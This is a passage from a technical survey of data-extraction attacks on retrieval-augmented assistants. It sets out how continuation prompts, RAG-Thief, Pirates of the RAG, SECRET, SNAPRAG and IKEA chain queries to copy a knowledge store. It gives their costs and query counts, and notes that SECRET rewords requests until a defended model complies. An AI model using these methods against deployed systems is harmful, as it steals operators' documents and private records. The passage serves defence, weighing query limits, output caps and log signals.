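The *Usage Pattern* guide for LlamaIndex, another widely used framework, describes a "context" mode that runs a new search on each user message alone and inserts the results into the model's standing instructions. A bare request to continue gives that search little to match, so the model can see where its last answer stopped but may no longer have the passage it was copying, and it might invent the rest.

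An attacker can avoid this by naming the subject again in each request, which turns continuation into query chaining. The attacker then has to think more about each request, and each one triggers a search that the operator can record.

Searching on the latest message alone also makes the assistant worse at ordinary conversation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions into clues and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. They ran 1.5 million such conversations across ten language models and seven retrieval methods. Compared with asking the whole question at once, answer quality fell by 16.3% on average when the system searched on the latest message alone, and by 11.7% when it searched on all the user's messages joined together. BM25, which matches keywords, was the only method that lost less with the latest message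 alone. An operator who picks this design to hinder copying would therefore usually get worse answers. Joining the user's messages recovers some of the quality, but when the user only asks to continue, the search still includes the subject from earlier messages and is likely to find the old chunks again.

**Some systems run a new search on a rewritten query.** A language model first turns the conversation and the latest message into one self-contained question, and the system searches on that. If a technician asks "and after a reset?", the system searches for information about resetting the boiler already under discussion. Similarly, a request to continue could become a question about the remaining steps for the fault code, and the retriever would return the same repair note. Continuation then works much as it would if the system had kept the fetched text, even though it kept none.

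How well a request to continue works depends on what the answering model receives. LlamaIndex's *Chat Engine* describes a mode that rewrites the question, sends it to the knowledge base and returns the answer directly. It warns that this mode can struggle with questions about the conversation itself, such as what the user asked earlier. An assistant built this way may have no record of where its last answer stopped and could restart the passage, so under a tight length cap the attacker would get the same opening lines twice. Another LlamaIndex mode combines the rewriting with the "context" mode and leaves the model freer to respond to the conversation.

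Rewriting does give a defender one advantage, a log that shows what the user was requesting with each "go on." The original messages alone are nearly useless for spotting extraction, but with the rewritten queries an operator can see that one user has requested the rest of forty repair notes in a row.

### Which designs developers use

Framework documentation shows what developers can easily build, which is only a rough guide to what companies run. LlamaIndex offers all the search arrangements above except joining every user message into one query. LlamaIndex's guide and LangChain's tutorial also describe a fourth arrangement, in which the model decides when to call a search tool. OpenAI's *File search* works this way too. deepset's *Conversational RAG Agent using InMemoryChatMessageStore*, a tutorial for the Haystack framework, likewise uses an agent that stores and reuses the chat history.

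When search is a tool, a defender needs to know how long its results remain in the model's input. In LangChain's tutorial, they stay there. A participant in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Getting erros when using file search and conversation state with gpt 4o* says that file-search results do not expire from a continued conversation, and advises developers to manage the input themselves, for example by keeping only one search result. This is one user's account, and the advice was about cost, but following it would also give an attacker less time to extract old passages.

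LangChain's current guide includes a design that keeps full passages away from the main model. The search tool writes each chunk to a file, subagents read and summarise the files, and the main agent writes its answer from the summaries. A request to continue would then mostly yield more summary. However, the design is intended to keep the main agent's input uncluttered, and the files remain on the system after the answer. Unless the operator restricts or deletes them, a user might persuade an agent to open them again.

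### How much history to remove

Deleting old passages from the conversation may not reduce answer quality much. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real multi-turn conversations and found that models given a reduced history often did about as well as models given all of it, partly because many follow-up questions make sense without the earlier replies. Another language model judged the quality, and the conversations were general, so an operator would want to repeat the test on its own users' questions.

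Removing only the older part of the conversation history would probably achieve little. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) measured how history affects a different kind of leak, the disclosure of email addresses and phone numbers that three older open models had memorised in training. The retrieval store contained none of these details, and each response was limited to 64 tokens. With retrieval on, models that kept the full history disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many items over ten turns as models whose history was cleared after every turn. Models that kept just one previous turn disclosed about as many as those that kept the full history.

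Those multiples are for memorised addresses, not fetched documents, so they do not transfer to a knowledge base. The last turn is probably important there too, because a continuation prompt needs only the passage that the model was just copying. If the boiler firm cuts its assistant's memory from ten turns to one but leaves the fetched chunks in that turn, all 1,200 tokens will still be available when the user next asks it to continue. They will remain available for later requests if each new turn carries the chunks forward.

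## Using each leaked passage to find the next: RAG-Thief and its successors

An attacker needs new queries to reach passages that continuation prompts can't draw out, but a list written in advance soon stops producing anything new. The attacker has to guess what the store contains, so the questions cluster around subjects an outsider would think of. A hundred questions about the boiler firm's products will cover fault codes, leaks and warranties many times over, but a note about a bad batch of gas valves sold to one housing association may never be among the four nearest chunks to any of them. *RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested a fixed list and found that its yield almost stopped growing after 100 queries.

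Adaptive chaining builds queries from the store's own text instead of the list. A leaked passage shows the attacker which products, names and phrases the documents use. A query that uses those terms is usually much closer to other passages in the store than an outsider's question would be.

### How RAG-Thief builds a query

RAG-Thief, published in November 2024, is a program that sends a query, copies any chunks out of the answer and uses them to write further queries. Once it has a command that makes the assistant reproduce the retrieved text, it keeps that command and changes only the search text.

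The program stores every chunk it has recovered, so that it can detect repeats, and keeps a queue of chunks it has not yet used to generate queries. It takes a chunk from the queue and has a small language model write what might come before or after it in the original document. The program uses each guess as the search text of a new query and adds any new chunk in the answer to the queue. The run ends when the program reaches its query limit or the queue is empty.

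The guesses don't have to be correct, because the retriever selects passages by similarity of meaning. Jiang and colleagues generated guesses with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models recovered only slightly more.

Suppose the boiler firm's procedure for a fault after a power cut fills chunks 41 to 44 of its store. In round one, the attacker knows only the firm's trade and sends a general passage about boilers that will not start. The retriever returns four chunks, all new to the attacker. Three cover ignition faults, and the other is chunk 42, which explains how to reset the control board and ends just before a test of the flame sensor.

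In round two, the attacker's model writes a plausible next paragraph about testing a flame sensor. The paragraph gives the wrong location for the sensor and a made-up resistance value, but it is still close in meaning to chunk 43, which contains the real test. The retriever returns chunk 43, chunk 42 again, and two new chunks about sensors in other boilers. In round three, the model writes text that might come before chunk 42, about power cuts and fault codes. The retriever returns chunk 41, along with chunks 42 and 43 and one of the ignition chunks from round one. The three rounds produced four, three and one new chunks, respectively.

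A low output cap would slow this chain. If an answer ends after the first 100 tokens of chunk 42, the attacker's guess at what comes next will be a guess at the rest of that chunk, so the retriever will probably return chunk 42 again. The attacker would need continuation prompts to finish the chunk before moving on to the next one.

### What RAG-Thief recovered

Jiang and colleagues tested RAG-Thief on doctor–patient exchanges, Enron emails and the first five chapters of the first Harry Potter book. Each store held 100 chunks, and the retriever fetched three at a time. With no prior knowledge of the contents, 200 queries recovered 51–54% of the medical chunks, 52–58% of the emails and 69–73% of the novel, depending on the target's language model. A fixed list of queries recovered 8–19%. On average, the copies differed from the originals by 1–5% of the text, mostly in punctuation.

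RAG-Thief's recovery rate exceeded 70% on all four assistants that the researchers built on commercial platforms, two on OpenAI's GPTs (71% and 77%) and two on ByteDance's Coze (83% and 89%). On local systems, it exceeded 70% in only four of 18 combinations of store, model and prior knowledge, all with the Harry Potter store. The paper's abstract claims over 70% for both local systems and commercial platforms.

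Jiang and colleagues attribute the novel's higher scores to its continuous story, which makes neighbouring text easier to guess. The guessing model may also have been trained on the book. Neither explanation fits the results from the GPTs, where the medical store leaked more than the novel.

These stores were also very small. The paper gives the length of the five chapters as 124,141 words, but the whole book has only about 77,000, so the figure is probably a character count, which would also fit the 31,000 tokens listed for the same text. In principle, 34 queries could have fetched all 100 chunks, and the attack had nearly six times that many.

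### Staying close or looking elsewhere

Jiang and colleagues later revised the attack and renamed it CopyBreakRAG. Qi and colleagues, who included it in their 2026 benchmark, describe it as alternating between queries far from anything already found and queries that rewrite the text around a leaked passage. The revision addresses the choice between exploitation and exploration that every adaptive attack has to make. Exploitation means searching near leaked text, where a hit is likely but may be a repeat. Exploration means searching somewhere unfamiliar, where a query may find a whole new subject or nothing useful. RAG-Thief's first version relied almost entirely on exploitation.

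Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, let the results decide. Their program extracts keywords, called anchors, from each recovered chunk and gives each one a relevance score. It picks a few anchors at random, favouring those with high scores, and has a small language model write a passage around them as the next search text. For an anchor with current score r, the rule for updating the score after each round is:

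- if the anchor has just appeared for the first time, it receives the highest score that any anchor now has;
- if it belongs to a chunk that the attacker already had, its score falls to r − γ, where γ is larger the more closely the anchor matches the repeated chunks;
- otherwise it keeps the score r.

In the boiler store, "flame sensor" would lose relevance as the same sensor notes kept coming back, so the program would choose "gas valve" more often. Low-scoring anchors still have some chance of selection, which keeps the search from settling on one subject. The attack stops when every score reaches zero. When left to run until then, the program recovered 95.8%, 78.8% and 88.8% of three stores of 1,000 chunks each, after 4,305, 9,805 and 8,155 attacks. The runs may be this long partly because the penalties γ are shares of a fixed total, so each anchor loses less per repeat as the list grows.

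Di Maio and colleagues also compared several methods at 300 attacks each:

| Store | Fixed list of questions | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 27.5% | 41.9% | 56.2% |
| Wikipedia passages | 20.6% | 10.6% | 20.1% |
| Biomedical texts | 12.3% | 11.3% | 27.4% |

RAG-Thief did worse than the fixed list on two of the three stores, and the relevance scores gave no advantage on the Wikipedia passages. The selection of chunks probably hurt RAG-Thief, because the researchers avoided taking several from the same area of knowledge, so the neighbouring passages it tried to guess were often not in the store. All three targets also used small open models, which sometimes failed to reproduce what the retriever had found. On the Wikipedia store, the Pirates queries reached 34.5% of the chunks, but only 20.1% leaked.

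SECRET, the attack that He and colleagues introduced in October 2025, switches explicitly between wide and local search. It first sends random passages of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia extracts, until one retrieves a new document. It then searches around that document by sending passages that mix its content with details from unrelated text. These details shift each query slightly, so that it retrieves nearby documents and not the same one every time. When the local search stops finding new documents, SECRET returns to random passages.

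He and colleagues argue against the more obvious strategy of moving each query as far as possible from everything already found. The vectors have so many dimensions that most of the space between documents is empty. A query that lands in an empty region still returns the nearest chunks, which the attacker may well already have.

On 1,000 medical documents with GPT-4o mini, SECRET recovered 32.5% using wide search alone, 42.0% using local search alone, and 52.2% using both. Giving priority to documents at the edge of a cluster raised this to 54.2%. That last gain is too small to be strong evidence that the rule helps, since the complete attack scored only 45.7% and 48.3% in the main tests on the same model and data. The larger gain from combining wide and local search is more convincing.

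SECRET's best-known result is weaker evidence for that search strategy. The paper's abstract reports 35% extraction from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where earlier attacks extracted nothing. The detailed results show that the earlier attacks scored zero when the system had an instruction against disclosure. SECRET recovered 34.0% in that test. Without the instruction, SECRET recovered 36.5% and the best earlier attack, a fixed list, recovered 11.1%. (The accompanying text says that Claude refused nearly all the earlier attacks even without the instruction, but the paper's own table gives refusal rates of 0% to 45%.)

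SECRET also uses a language model to reword its request until the target complies, and against a defended system this matters more than the choice of where to search next. Removing that component from a version that used only wide search cut extraction from 32.5% to zero. Two undefended systems that refused neither SECRET nor Jiang and colleagues' attack provide a fairer test of the search strategy. SECRET extracted 48.3% against the other attack's 39.2% on GPT-4o mini, and 48.7% against 44.7% on DeepSeek-V3.

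### When neighbouring text leads back to itself

RAG-Thief's results show how often a chain of queries retrieves the same chunks again. Each of the 200 queries retrieved three chunks, for a total of 600 retrievals from a store of 100 chunks. Picking three chunks at random each time would have covered more than 99% of the store. RAG-Thief recovered 51% to 79%, counting the runs with prior knowledge of the contents, so only about one retrieval in ten added a chunk to its collection. Most of the rest must have been repeats, though the model may also have failed to reproduce some new chunks.

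In their 2026 benchmark, Qi and colleagues measured this repetition by dividing the number of different chunks retrieved by the total number of retrievals. CopyBreakRAG averaged 26.5% across four datasets. Qi and colleagues explain that queries built from the text before and after a known passage overlap, so they retrieve the same material.

Near-identical queries are only part of the problem. When the benchmark rejected any new query that was too similar to an earlier one, CopyBreakRAG's score rose only to 27.7%. The attack still searches the same neighbourhood, because two queries can differ in wording and even in vector yet have the same nearest chunks, particularly when both start from the same page.

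DGEA, an attack that aims away from known chunks, scored 60.9% in the same benchmark, which seems to contradict He and colleagues' argument against that strategy. But DGEA's score dropped sharply when the attacker's embedding model differed from the target's, while CopyBreakRAG's stayed about the same. An attacker who doesn't know the target's embedding model may therefore do better with CopyBreakRAG, even though it is more repetitive.

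*Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on extracting the memories of AI agents, states that varying the concepts in a query covers more of a store than continuing passages forwards and backwards. The claim refers to IKEA, an attack that uses ordinary-looking questions. The benchmark only partly supports it. IKEA scored 24.5%, slightly below CopyBreakRAG, and did better than CopyBreakRAG only with the filter for varied queries, when it scored 35.5%.

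How soon a continuation chain runs out depends heavily on the store. Di Maio and colleagues let RAG-Thief reuse old chunks when its queue was empty, but on the biomedical texts it still stopped after 242 attacks, with 13.6% recovered. When Coşğun and colleagues reproduced that target, the chain ended after 350 queries with 16.5% recovered. Yet the same attack recovered 84.0% of one collection of research papers and 77.0% of another. An early stop reflects the particular attack and store, so it doesn't show that the remaining documents are out of reach.

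### What chunk overlap does to the chain

When chunks overlap, the attacker can find an adjacent chunk more reliably than by guessing its text. If the last lines of chunk 42 are also the first lines of chunk 43, a query made from those lines matches both. RAG-Thief uses this overlap where it can, and relies on guessed continuations when chunks don't overlap.

The same shared lines also make the chain repeat itself, because a query taken from them is likely to return chunk 42 along with chunk 43. If chunks are c tokens long and share o tokens with each neighbour, a chain that moves through a document in order gains at most

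c − o

new tokens from each further chunk. In RAG-Thief's tests the overlap was up to a fifth of a chunk, so a new chunk could be as little as four-fifths new text. Where chunks overlap by half, a chunk whose neighbours on both sides had already leaked would contain nothing new at all.

When chunks overlap, the share of chunks recovered can therefore understate how much of the text has leaked. If each chunk overlaps the next by half its length, an attacker who holds every second chunk has about 50% of the chunks but practically all of the text. If the overlap is a fifth, the same share of chunks contains about 62% of the text.

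Removing the overlap would eliminate the shortcut, but RAG-Thief could still guess what comes next, and honest users would more often receive passages cut off mid-thought. Removing it might even help the attacker get more from each fetch. In the benchmark, every attack did worse against fixed-length chunks with a 20% overlap than against whole records such as emails. Qi and colleagues attribute this to both the repeated text and the way fixed lengths break up the content. Their comparison changed both at once, so it does not show how much the overlap alone contributed.

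### What the chain leaves in a query log

These attack papers measure what leaked and do not examine the target's logs, but the attacks' designs suggest they would leave several traces there. RAG-Thief repeats the same command in every query. Its guessed continuations are at least 1,000 tokens long, which is nearly as much text as the boiler assistant fetches for a question. A technician's question might be 20 tokens long. Pirates of the RAG writes shorter queries but tries another command whenever one fails. On the Wikipedia target, its 300 attacks took 716 messages.

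The queries also come at an unusually steady pace. Di Maio and colleagues report that RAG-Thief took about 15 to 20 seconds on average to write each query, while their own program took 11 to 15. At that rate, writing the queries for the longest Pirates run would take about 30 hours, not counting the wait for answers.

An attacker could change the wording, length or timing of the queries, but it is harder to hide how each query depends on earlier answers, because the attack uses those answers to find the next passage. In the boiler example, the second query resembles the end of chunk 42, which the assistant had disclosed one message earlier. The retriever then returns chunks 43 and 41, with chunk 42 appearing every time. Over a longer run, the log would show the search moving back and forth through one document after another, with a growing share of repeated chunks. An operator can see this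 only if the log records which chunks each query fetched as well as what the user typed.

A technician working through a repair also produces this pattern over three or four chunks, because they ask about each next step using words from the last answer. The attacker keeps going through hundreds of chunks, across products that no single repair would involve.

Exploratory queries stand out because they match the store poorly. For example, a boiler assistant's store will have no good match for a paragraph of encyclopaedia text about a medieval siege. SECRET sends such passages mainly at the start and whenever its local search stops finding new text, so they may be a small part of the log. Local queries are harder to detect this way. In the benchmark, because CopyBreakRAG's queries came from the store's own text, they typically had similarity scores of around 0.4 with the chunks they fetched,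 compared with about 0.2 for DGEA's.

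## How many queries an extraction takes: the SNAPRAG measurements

To set a useful query limit, an operator needs to know how many queries a chain takes. The original tests of RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG used different stores, settings and stopping points, so their query counts aren't comparable. In November 2026, Coşğun and colleagues published a test of both attacks and a new one, SNAPRAG, on the same five targets. Each target held 1,000 single-chunk documents.

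SNAPRAG takes a chunk it has recovered and replaces some of its words until the text is a chosen distance from everything seen so far, as measured by the attacker's own embedding model. It makes several variants of each chunk and sends the most distant ones first. Unlike the two older attacks, it doesn't need a language model to write its queries.

All five targets used small open language models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, but they differed in embedding model and in k, the number of chunks fetched per query. The researchers allowed each attack 2,000 queries on three targets and 1,000 on the other two. They used three measures:

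- the extraction rate, which is the share of the 1,000 chunks recovered nearly word for word (a ROUGE-L score above 0.5);
- the number of queries needed to recover 50% of the chunks;
- queries per new chunk, which is the number of queries sent divided by the number of different chunks recovered.

The results for SNAPRAG, on targets without defences, were:

| Store | k | Query limit | Extraction rate | Queries to reach 50% | Queries per new chunk |
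|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 3 | 2,000 | 69.7% | 997 | 2.87 |
| Wikipedia passages | 5 | 2,000 | 68.5% | 942 | 2.92 |
| Mixed subjects | 5 | 2,000 | 79.3% | 453 | 2.52 |
| COVID-19 research | 10 | 1,000 | 92.1% | 219 | 1.09 |
| Scientific papers | 10 | 1,000 | 96.9% | 208 | 1.03 |

(The same paper also tests the attacks against a moderation model, which a later section covers.)

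Each query fetched ten chunks, so a figure of 1.03 queries per new chunk means that most of the fetched chunks were repeats. On all five targets, only 7% to 12% were new.

The averages also don't show how much the attack slows down. On the mixed store, the first 1,000 queries recovered 708 chunks and the second 1,000 recovered only 85, so the number of queries per new chunk rose from 1.4 to about 12.

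The two stores that leaked fastest had the highest k, but they also had the largest language model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of k. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied k alone while running their RAGCrawler attack on a store of COVID-19 research. They counted a chunk as covered once the retriever had fetched it. Within 1,000 queries, coverage reached about 28% with k at 5 and over 60% with k at 20. Fetching more chunks to improve answers therefore also makes each query more useful to an attacker.

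### SNAPRAG against the earlier attacks

This table gives the number of queries each attack needed to recover half of the store, with its extraction rate at the query limit in brackets:

| Store | SNAPRAG | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 997 (69.7%) | not reached (16.5%) | 1,379 (61.0%) |
| Wikipedia passages | 942 (68.5%) | 1,186 (56.2%) | 1,671 (53.2%) |
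| Mixed subjects | 453 (79.3%) | 2,112 (48.7%) | 798 (71.6%) |
| COVID-19 research | 219 (92.1%) | 259 (84.0%) | 923 (51.9%) |
| Scientific papers | 208 (96.9%) | 411 (77.0%) | 1,409 (41.7%) |

(Two of the counts exceed the query limit because the researchers let those attacks run on until they reached 50%.)

According to the paper's abstract, SNAPRAG needs up to 6.77 times fewer queries than existing attacks. That figure comes from the comparison with Pirates of the RAG on the scientific papers, where RAG-Thief did much better than Pirates of the RAG. Compared with the stronger of these two older attacks on each target, SNAPRAG needs between 1.18 and 1.98 times fewer queries.

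Some of this advantage comes from the command that tells the model to copy its passages, rather than from the choice of what to search for. Coşğun and colleagues gave the older attacks SNAPRAG's command and its method of reading the answers. Pirates of the RAG then needed only 855 queries to recover half of the Wikipedia store, fewer than SNAPRAG. But on the mixed store the same change made it much worse, and it had not recovered half after 10,000 queries. For the comparison, the researchers had also limited Pirates of the RAG to one of its several commands, because trying more would have used up its queries faster.

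Results for the same attack can also differ greatly between laboratories. Yao and colleagues ran RAG-Thief for 1,000 queries on samples of the same two research collections, with k at 10 and a similar language model. The attack reached 13.1% of the COVID-19 store and 5.3% of the scientific papers. In the SNAPRAG tests, which were meant to replicate that setup, it reached 86.2% and 78.7%. The two groups used different models to write RAG-Thief's queries, but Yao and colleagues also tried a model from the same family as the one in the replication, and coverage stayed below 30% on both stores. Differences in the attack's code or in the copying command may explain the rest of the gap. For an operator, the small number of queries the best attack needed is therefore more important than the ranking of the attacks.

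Even the SNAPRAG counts are approximate. The paper's appendix gives a second set of counts for reaching 50%, which differ from the first by up to 9% (for example, 910 queries instead of 997 on the biomedical store).

### What half a store costs

By the time SNAPRAG had recovered half of a store, the target's language model had processed 0.7 to 1.4 million input tokens and generated 0.5 to 1.0 million output tokens. Coşğun and colleagues applied several providers' list prices to these totals. Extracting half a store would cost $33 to $60 at the price of GPT-6 Astra and 33 to 60 cents at that of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. These estimates are based only on the recorded traffic. The researchers did not attack either model, and a different model might refuse the requests or produce answers of a different length.

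At the GPT-6 Astra price, extracting even half a store costs more than the $18 calculated for a full copy of the boiler firm's notes, probably because most of the targets' input and output was repetition.

Sending fewer queries usually lowered the cost. On the Wikipedia store, however, SNAPRAG sent fewer queries than Pirates of the RAG but would cost more at the GPT-6 Astra price ($57.79 versus $54.91), because its queries drew longer answers. The language models that write the older attacks' queries would add $41 to $395 at the same price, though an attacker can avoid this charge by running a small model locally.

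SNAPRAG takes more computing time, however. Recovering half of each store takes between 22 and 27 hours, calculated by multiplying the average time per query by the number of queries, with one graphics processor for the attack and another for the target. RAG-Thief needed only about six hours on the COVID-19 store. The extra time is a small drawback for an attacker under a daily query limit, who can prepare the next day's queries while waiting for the limit to reset.

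### Compared with drawing chunks at random

A simple benchmark for these counts is blind sampling, in which every query returns k different chunks chosen at random from a store of M. Any given chunk has a chance of k/M of appearing in one draw, so it has a chance of (1 − k/M)^q of being missed by all q draws. The expected coverage is therefore

1 − (1 − k/M)^q

With M at 1,000, blind sampling should cover half the store after 231 queries when k is 3, 139 when k is 5, and 69 when k is 10. SNAPRAG needed from 3.0 times as many queries (on the scientific papers) to 6.8 times as many (on the Wikipedia store).

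An attacker would not necessarily do better by asking random questions, because these do not return random chunks, and an outsider has no way to draw evenly from a store they cannot see. An attack could also take fewer queries than the formula gives. If it never fetched the same chunk twice, it would cover half of each store in 50 to 167 queries, depending on k.

The comparison measures how far real retrieval falls short of an even draw. Some chunks are close to many possible queries and are retrieved repeatedly, while others are rarely among the nearest k to any query. *Studying Retrievability of Publications and Datasets in an Integrated Retrieval System* (2022), a study of how easily searches bring up each item in a collection, reports that the pattern depends on the retrieval model. Yao and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed only the target's embedding model. RAGCrawler's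 coverage after 1,000 queries rose from 49.4% to 76.5% on the COVID-19 research, but fell from 80.7% to 72.8% on a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers.

The last part of a store also takes longer than the formula predicts. Under blind sampling, reaching 90% takes about 3.3 times as many queries as reaching 50%. RAGCrawler needed 7 to 12 times as many on three stores, and on the COVID-19 research it had covered only 72.5% after 5,000 queries. This could be because few queries reach some chunks or because the attack was running out of new queries, and the formula can't distinguish between the two.

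### From queries to days

If a system limits queries per day, these counts determine how many days an extraction takes. The table gives the number of days, rounded up, for SNAPRAG's lowest and highest query counts for recovering half of a 1,000-chunk store.

| Queries allowed per account per day | 208 queries, one account | 208 queries, ten accounts | 997 queries, one account | 997 queries, ten accounts |
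|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 days | 2 days | 50 days | 5 days |
| 100 | 3 days | 1 day | 10 days | 1 day |
| 500 | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 1 day |

The ten-account columns assume that the accounts share results and that the operator does not link them. The one-day entries are close to the fastest SNAPRAG ran on its single graphics processor, so a limit of 500 queries a day would hardly slow it on similar equipment.

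A limit of 20 queries a day, the strictest in the table, noticeably slows an attacker with one account, but it may be too low for a technician who uses the assistant throughout a shift. It also delays the extraction of half the store much longer than the extraction of a tenth. The boiler firm, with 1,000 chunks and k at 4, was willing to lose a tenth of its notes. An attacker who never retrieved the same chunk twice could collect those 100 chunks in 25 queries, finishing on the second day. Real attacks take longer because they retrieve some chunks more than once, but repeats are least common at the beginning.

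In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) argue that falling yields favour query limits. They attacked systems that retrieve one image per query, and the last 500 of 2,500 queries found only a fifth to a third as many new images as the first 500. They reason that a limit removes the least productive queries first and so harms the operator proportionally less than the attacker. They did not test this, and the SNAPRAG results suggest a problem, because a limit leaves the attacker's most productive queries in place. On the mixed store, cutting the limit from 2,000 queries to 1,000 would have protected only 85 of the 793 chunks that leaked. A limit has to take effect while the attack is still finding new chunks quickly.

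The figures in the table also depend on the size of the store. With k fixed, the blind-sampling formula gives about ten times as many queries to cover half of a store ten times the size. But the attacker still collects many documents before reaching half. Jica and colleagues attacked image stores that held between 10,537 and 79,793 items, and 2,500 queries reached a similar number of different images in each, between 631 and 1,043. That was about 1% of the largest store and up to 10% of the smallest.

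### Adding an output cap

SNAPRAG's targets gave long answers, averaging about 2,500 tokens on the scientific papers, or roughly 250 for each of the ten chunks fetched. A cap on answer length below that total (k times the chunk length) would raise the number of messages needed. The increase can be calculated, but Coşğun and colleagues did not vary the cap, so they did not measure it.

With a cap of 400 tokens, copying a full answer would take seven responses (the first answer and six continuations), so the 208 queries would become 1,456 messages. Most of those messages would contain repeated chunks, however, and an attacker who could skip the repeats would need fewer. The 500 new chunks total about 125,000 tokens, which would fit into 313 responses, so the true count would probably be between 313 and 1,456. With a cap of 100 tokens, the same calculation gives a range of 1,250 to 5,200.

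At 100 messages a day from one account, extracting half the store would then take 4 to 15 days under the 400-token cap and 13 to 52 days under the 100-token cap, compared with 3 days without a cap. The cap therefore slows extraction under a daily limit, provided that the limit counts continuation prompts as well as new questions. If the operator counts only searches, continuation prompts may not count toward the limit, and the cap would then not add any days.

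These estimates assume that the assistant still has the fetched text when the user asks it to continue. They also assume that SNAPRAG works as well from fragments as from whole chunks. If it doesn't, the counts would be higher.

### Limits on tool calls

An assistant that decides when to search may do so several times before answering one message, so counting messages understates how much text the system has fetched. Agent frameworks usually limit tool calls per user request, typically to between 5 and 20, according to *Isolated but Exposed*. If the boiler assistant searched 20 times for one message, with k at 4, it could fetch 80 chunks. An operator who sets a daily limit should therefore count searches as well as messages.

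The same study, from July 2026, also examined these limits against a different attacker, an outside tool that tries to collect the private memories an agent keeps about its user. The limit restricted how much the tool could collect during one request, but the allowance resets with every request, so the tool could resume extraction in later requests with no limit on the total.

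## Chains of ordinary-looking questions: the IKEA attack

RAG-Thief, Pirates of the RAG and SNAPRAG all send a command to copy text, which a defender can look for. An attacker who wants only the information can instead ask questions that any customer might ask. The assistant then answers in its own words, often in a few sentences, so a cap on answer length that suits honest users rarely hinders the attack.

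### How IKEA chooses its questions

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called IKEA, short for Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack. It starts from the general subject of the store, which an assistant's public description usually reveals. A language model lists varied terms related to the subject, then writes a natural question about one of them. For the boiler firm, the list might include ignition, frost protection and warranty claims. The attack did almost as well when the program had to infer the subject from the assistant's answers to general questions.

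Each answer helps the program choose the next question. If the assistant refuses, doesn't know or replies with something only loosely related, the store probably holds little on that term, so the program becomes less likely to pick similar terms. If the answer is informative, the program looks for a new term that relates to the answer but is as far as possible in meaning from the question it just asked. For example, the answer to a question about frost protection might mention frozen condensate pipes, and the next question could be about where those pipes should drain. When the questions or answers start to resemble earlier ones, the program abandons that line of questions and returns to its list.

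A close match between question and answer suggests that the store has many documents on the subject, so the program takes smaller steps there. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on three stores and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 between the closeness of the match and the number of nearby documents, which makes the match a useful but rough guide.

### What 256 questions reached

The researchers sent 256 questions to each of five stores. The target systems used either Llama 3.1 8B or the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o wrote the attack's questions. The table gives results for a Llama system without defences. The "new documents" columns show how many different documents the attack reached through questions the system didn't refuse, as a share of all the documents fetched. Word overlap is the average ROUGE-L score, from 0 to 1, between an answer and the fetched document it most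 resembles.

| Store | Documents in the dataset | New documents, IKEA | New documents, best earlier attack | Word overlap, IKEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient–doctor exchanges | 112,000 | 87% | 41% | 0.28 |
| Harry Potter questions and answers | 26,000 | 67% | 27% | 0.30 |
| Pokémon descriptions | 1,270 | 61% | 29% | 0.27 |
| General knowledge | 5,330,000 | 65% | 13% | 0.25 |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 58% | 14% | 0.13 |

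Four standard defences barely changed IKEA's results. IKEA never asks for a copy of the text, so its low word overlap is expected. DGEA, which does ask for a copy, had a word overlap of 0.96 on the patient–doctor store.

The paper's introduction misleadingly describes IKEA's best result as extracting over 91% of text chunks. The figure is the share of fetches that returned a new document, not the share of the store that was extracted. If the system passed four documents to the model per question, as in some of the paper's tests, 256 questions would have fetched 1,024 documents, about 930 of them new. That is less than 1% of the 112,000 patient–doctor exchanges. On the small Pokémon store, the same calculation gives about 625 new documents, or half the collection.

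The shares in the table are also far above the 24.5% that IKEA scored in the 2026 benchmark on nearly the same measure.

Much of the gain comes from spreading the questions across varied topics. In a shorter test on the patient–doctor store, questions generated by a language model alone reached new documents in 45% of fetches. Choosing terms at random from a varied list raised this to 73%, and the two methods of learning from answers raised it to 92%. Simply expanding on the latest answer reached only 27%, which fits RAG-Thief's tendency to retrieve the same passages repeatedly.

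To check that the answers did not come only from the model's training, Wang and colleagues asked the model the same 256 questions without a store. Word overlap with the documents fell from 0.27–0.30 to 0.11–0.15 on three datasets, so the store had supplied details that the model alone did not. The attack also worked on news stories and research papers published after the models' training data ended.

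The questions do have one unusual feature. On the Pokémon store, they averaged about 93 tokens, which is long for a customer's question.

### Planning from everything learned so far

IKEA's next step depends mostly on the latest answer, whereas RAGCrawler, designed by Yao and colleagues, uses all the answers so far. After each answer, a language model picks out the facts and adds them to a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states how two things are related. The program then looks for gaps. For example, if the graph links most of the boiler firm's fault codes to a spare part but leaves one unlinked, the program asks which part that fault requires. It also favours subjects that have yielded many new facts or that it has seldom tried.

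The case for planning this way is mathematical. Let D be the store and D<sub>k</sub>(q) the k documents that the retriever fetches for a question q. After B questions, coverage is

|D<sub>k</sub>(q<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ D<sub>k</sub>(q<sub>B</sub>)| / |D|

The union counts each document once, so the expected number of new documents from any particular question can only fall as the attacker collects more. For problems with this property, always asking the question with the most expected new documents achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected coverage of the best possible strategy with the same number of questions.

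An attacker cannot calculate that gain without seeing what the retriever fetches. RAGCrawler estimates it from the growth of its graph, so the 63% guarantee applies to the ideal rule, not to the program.

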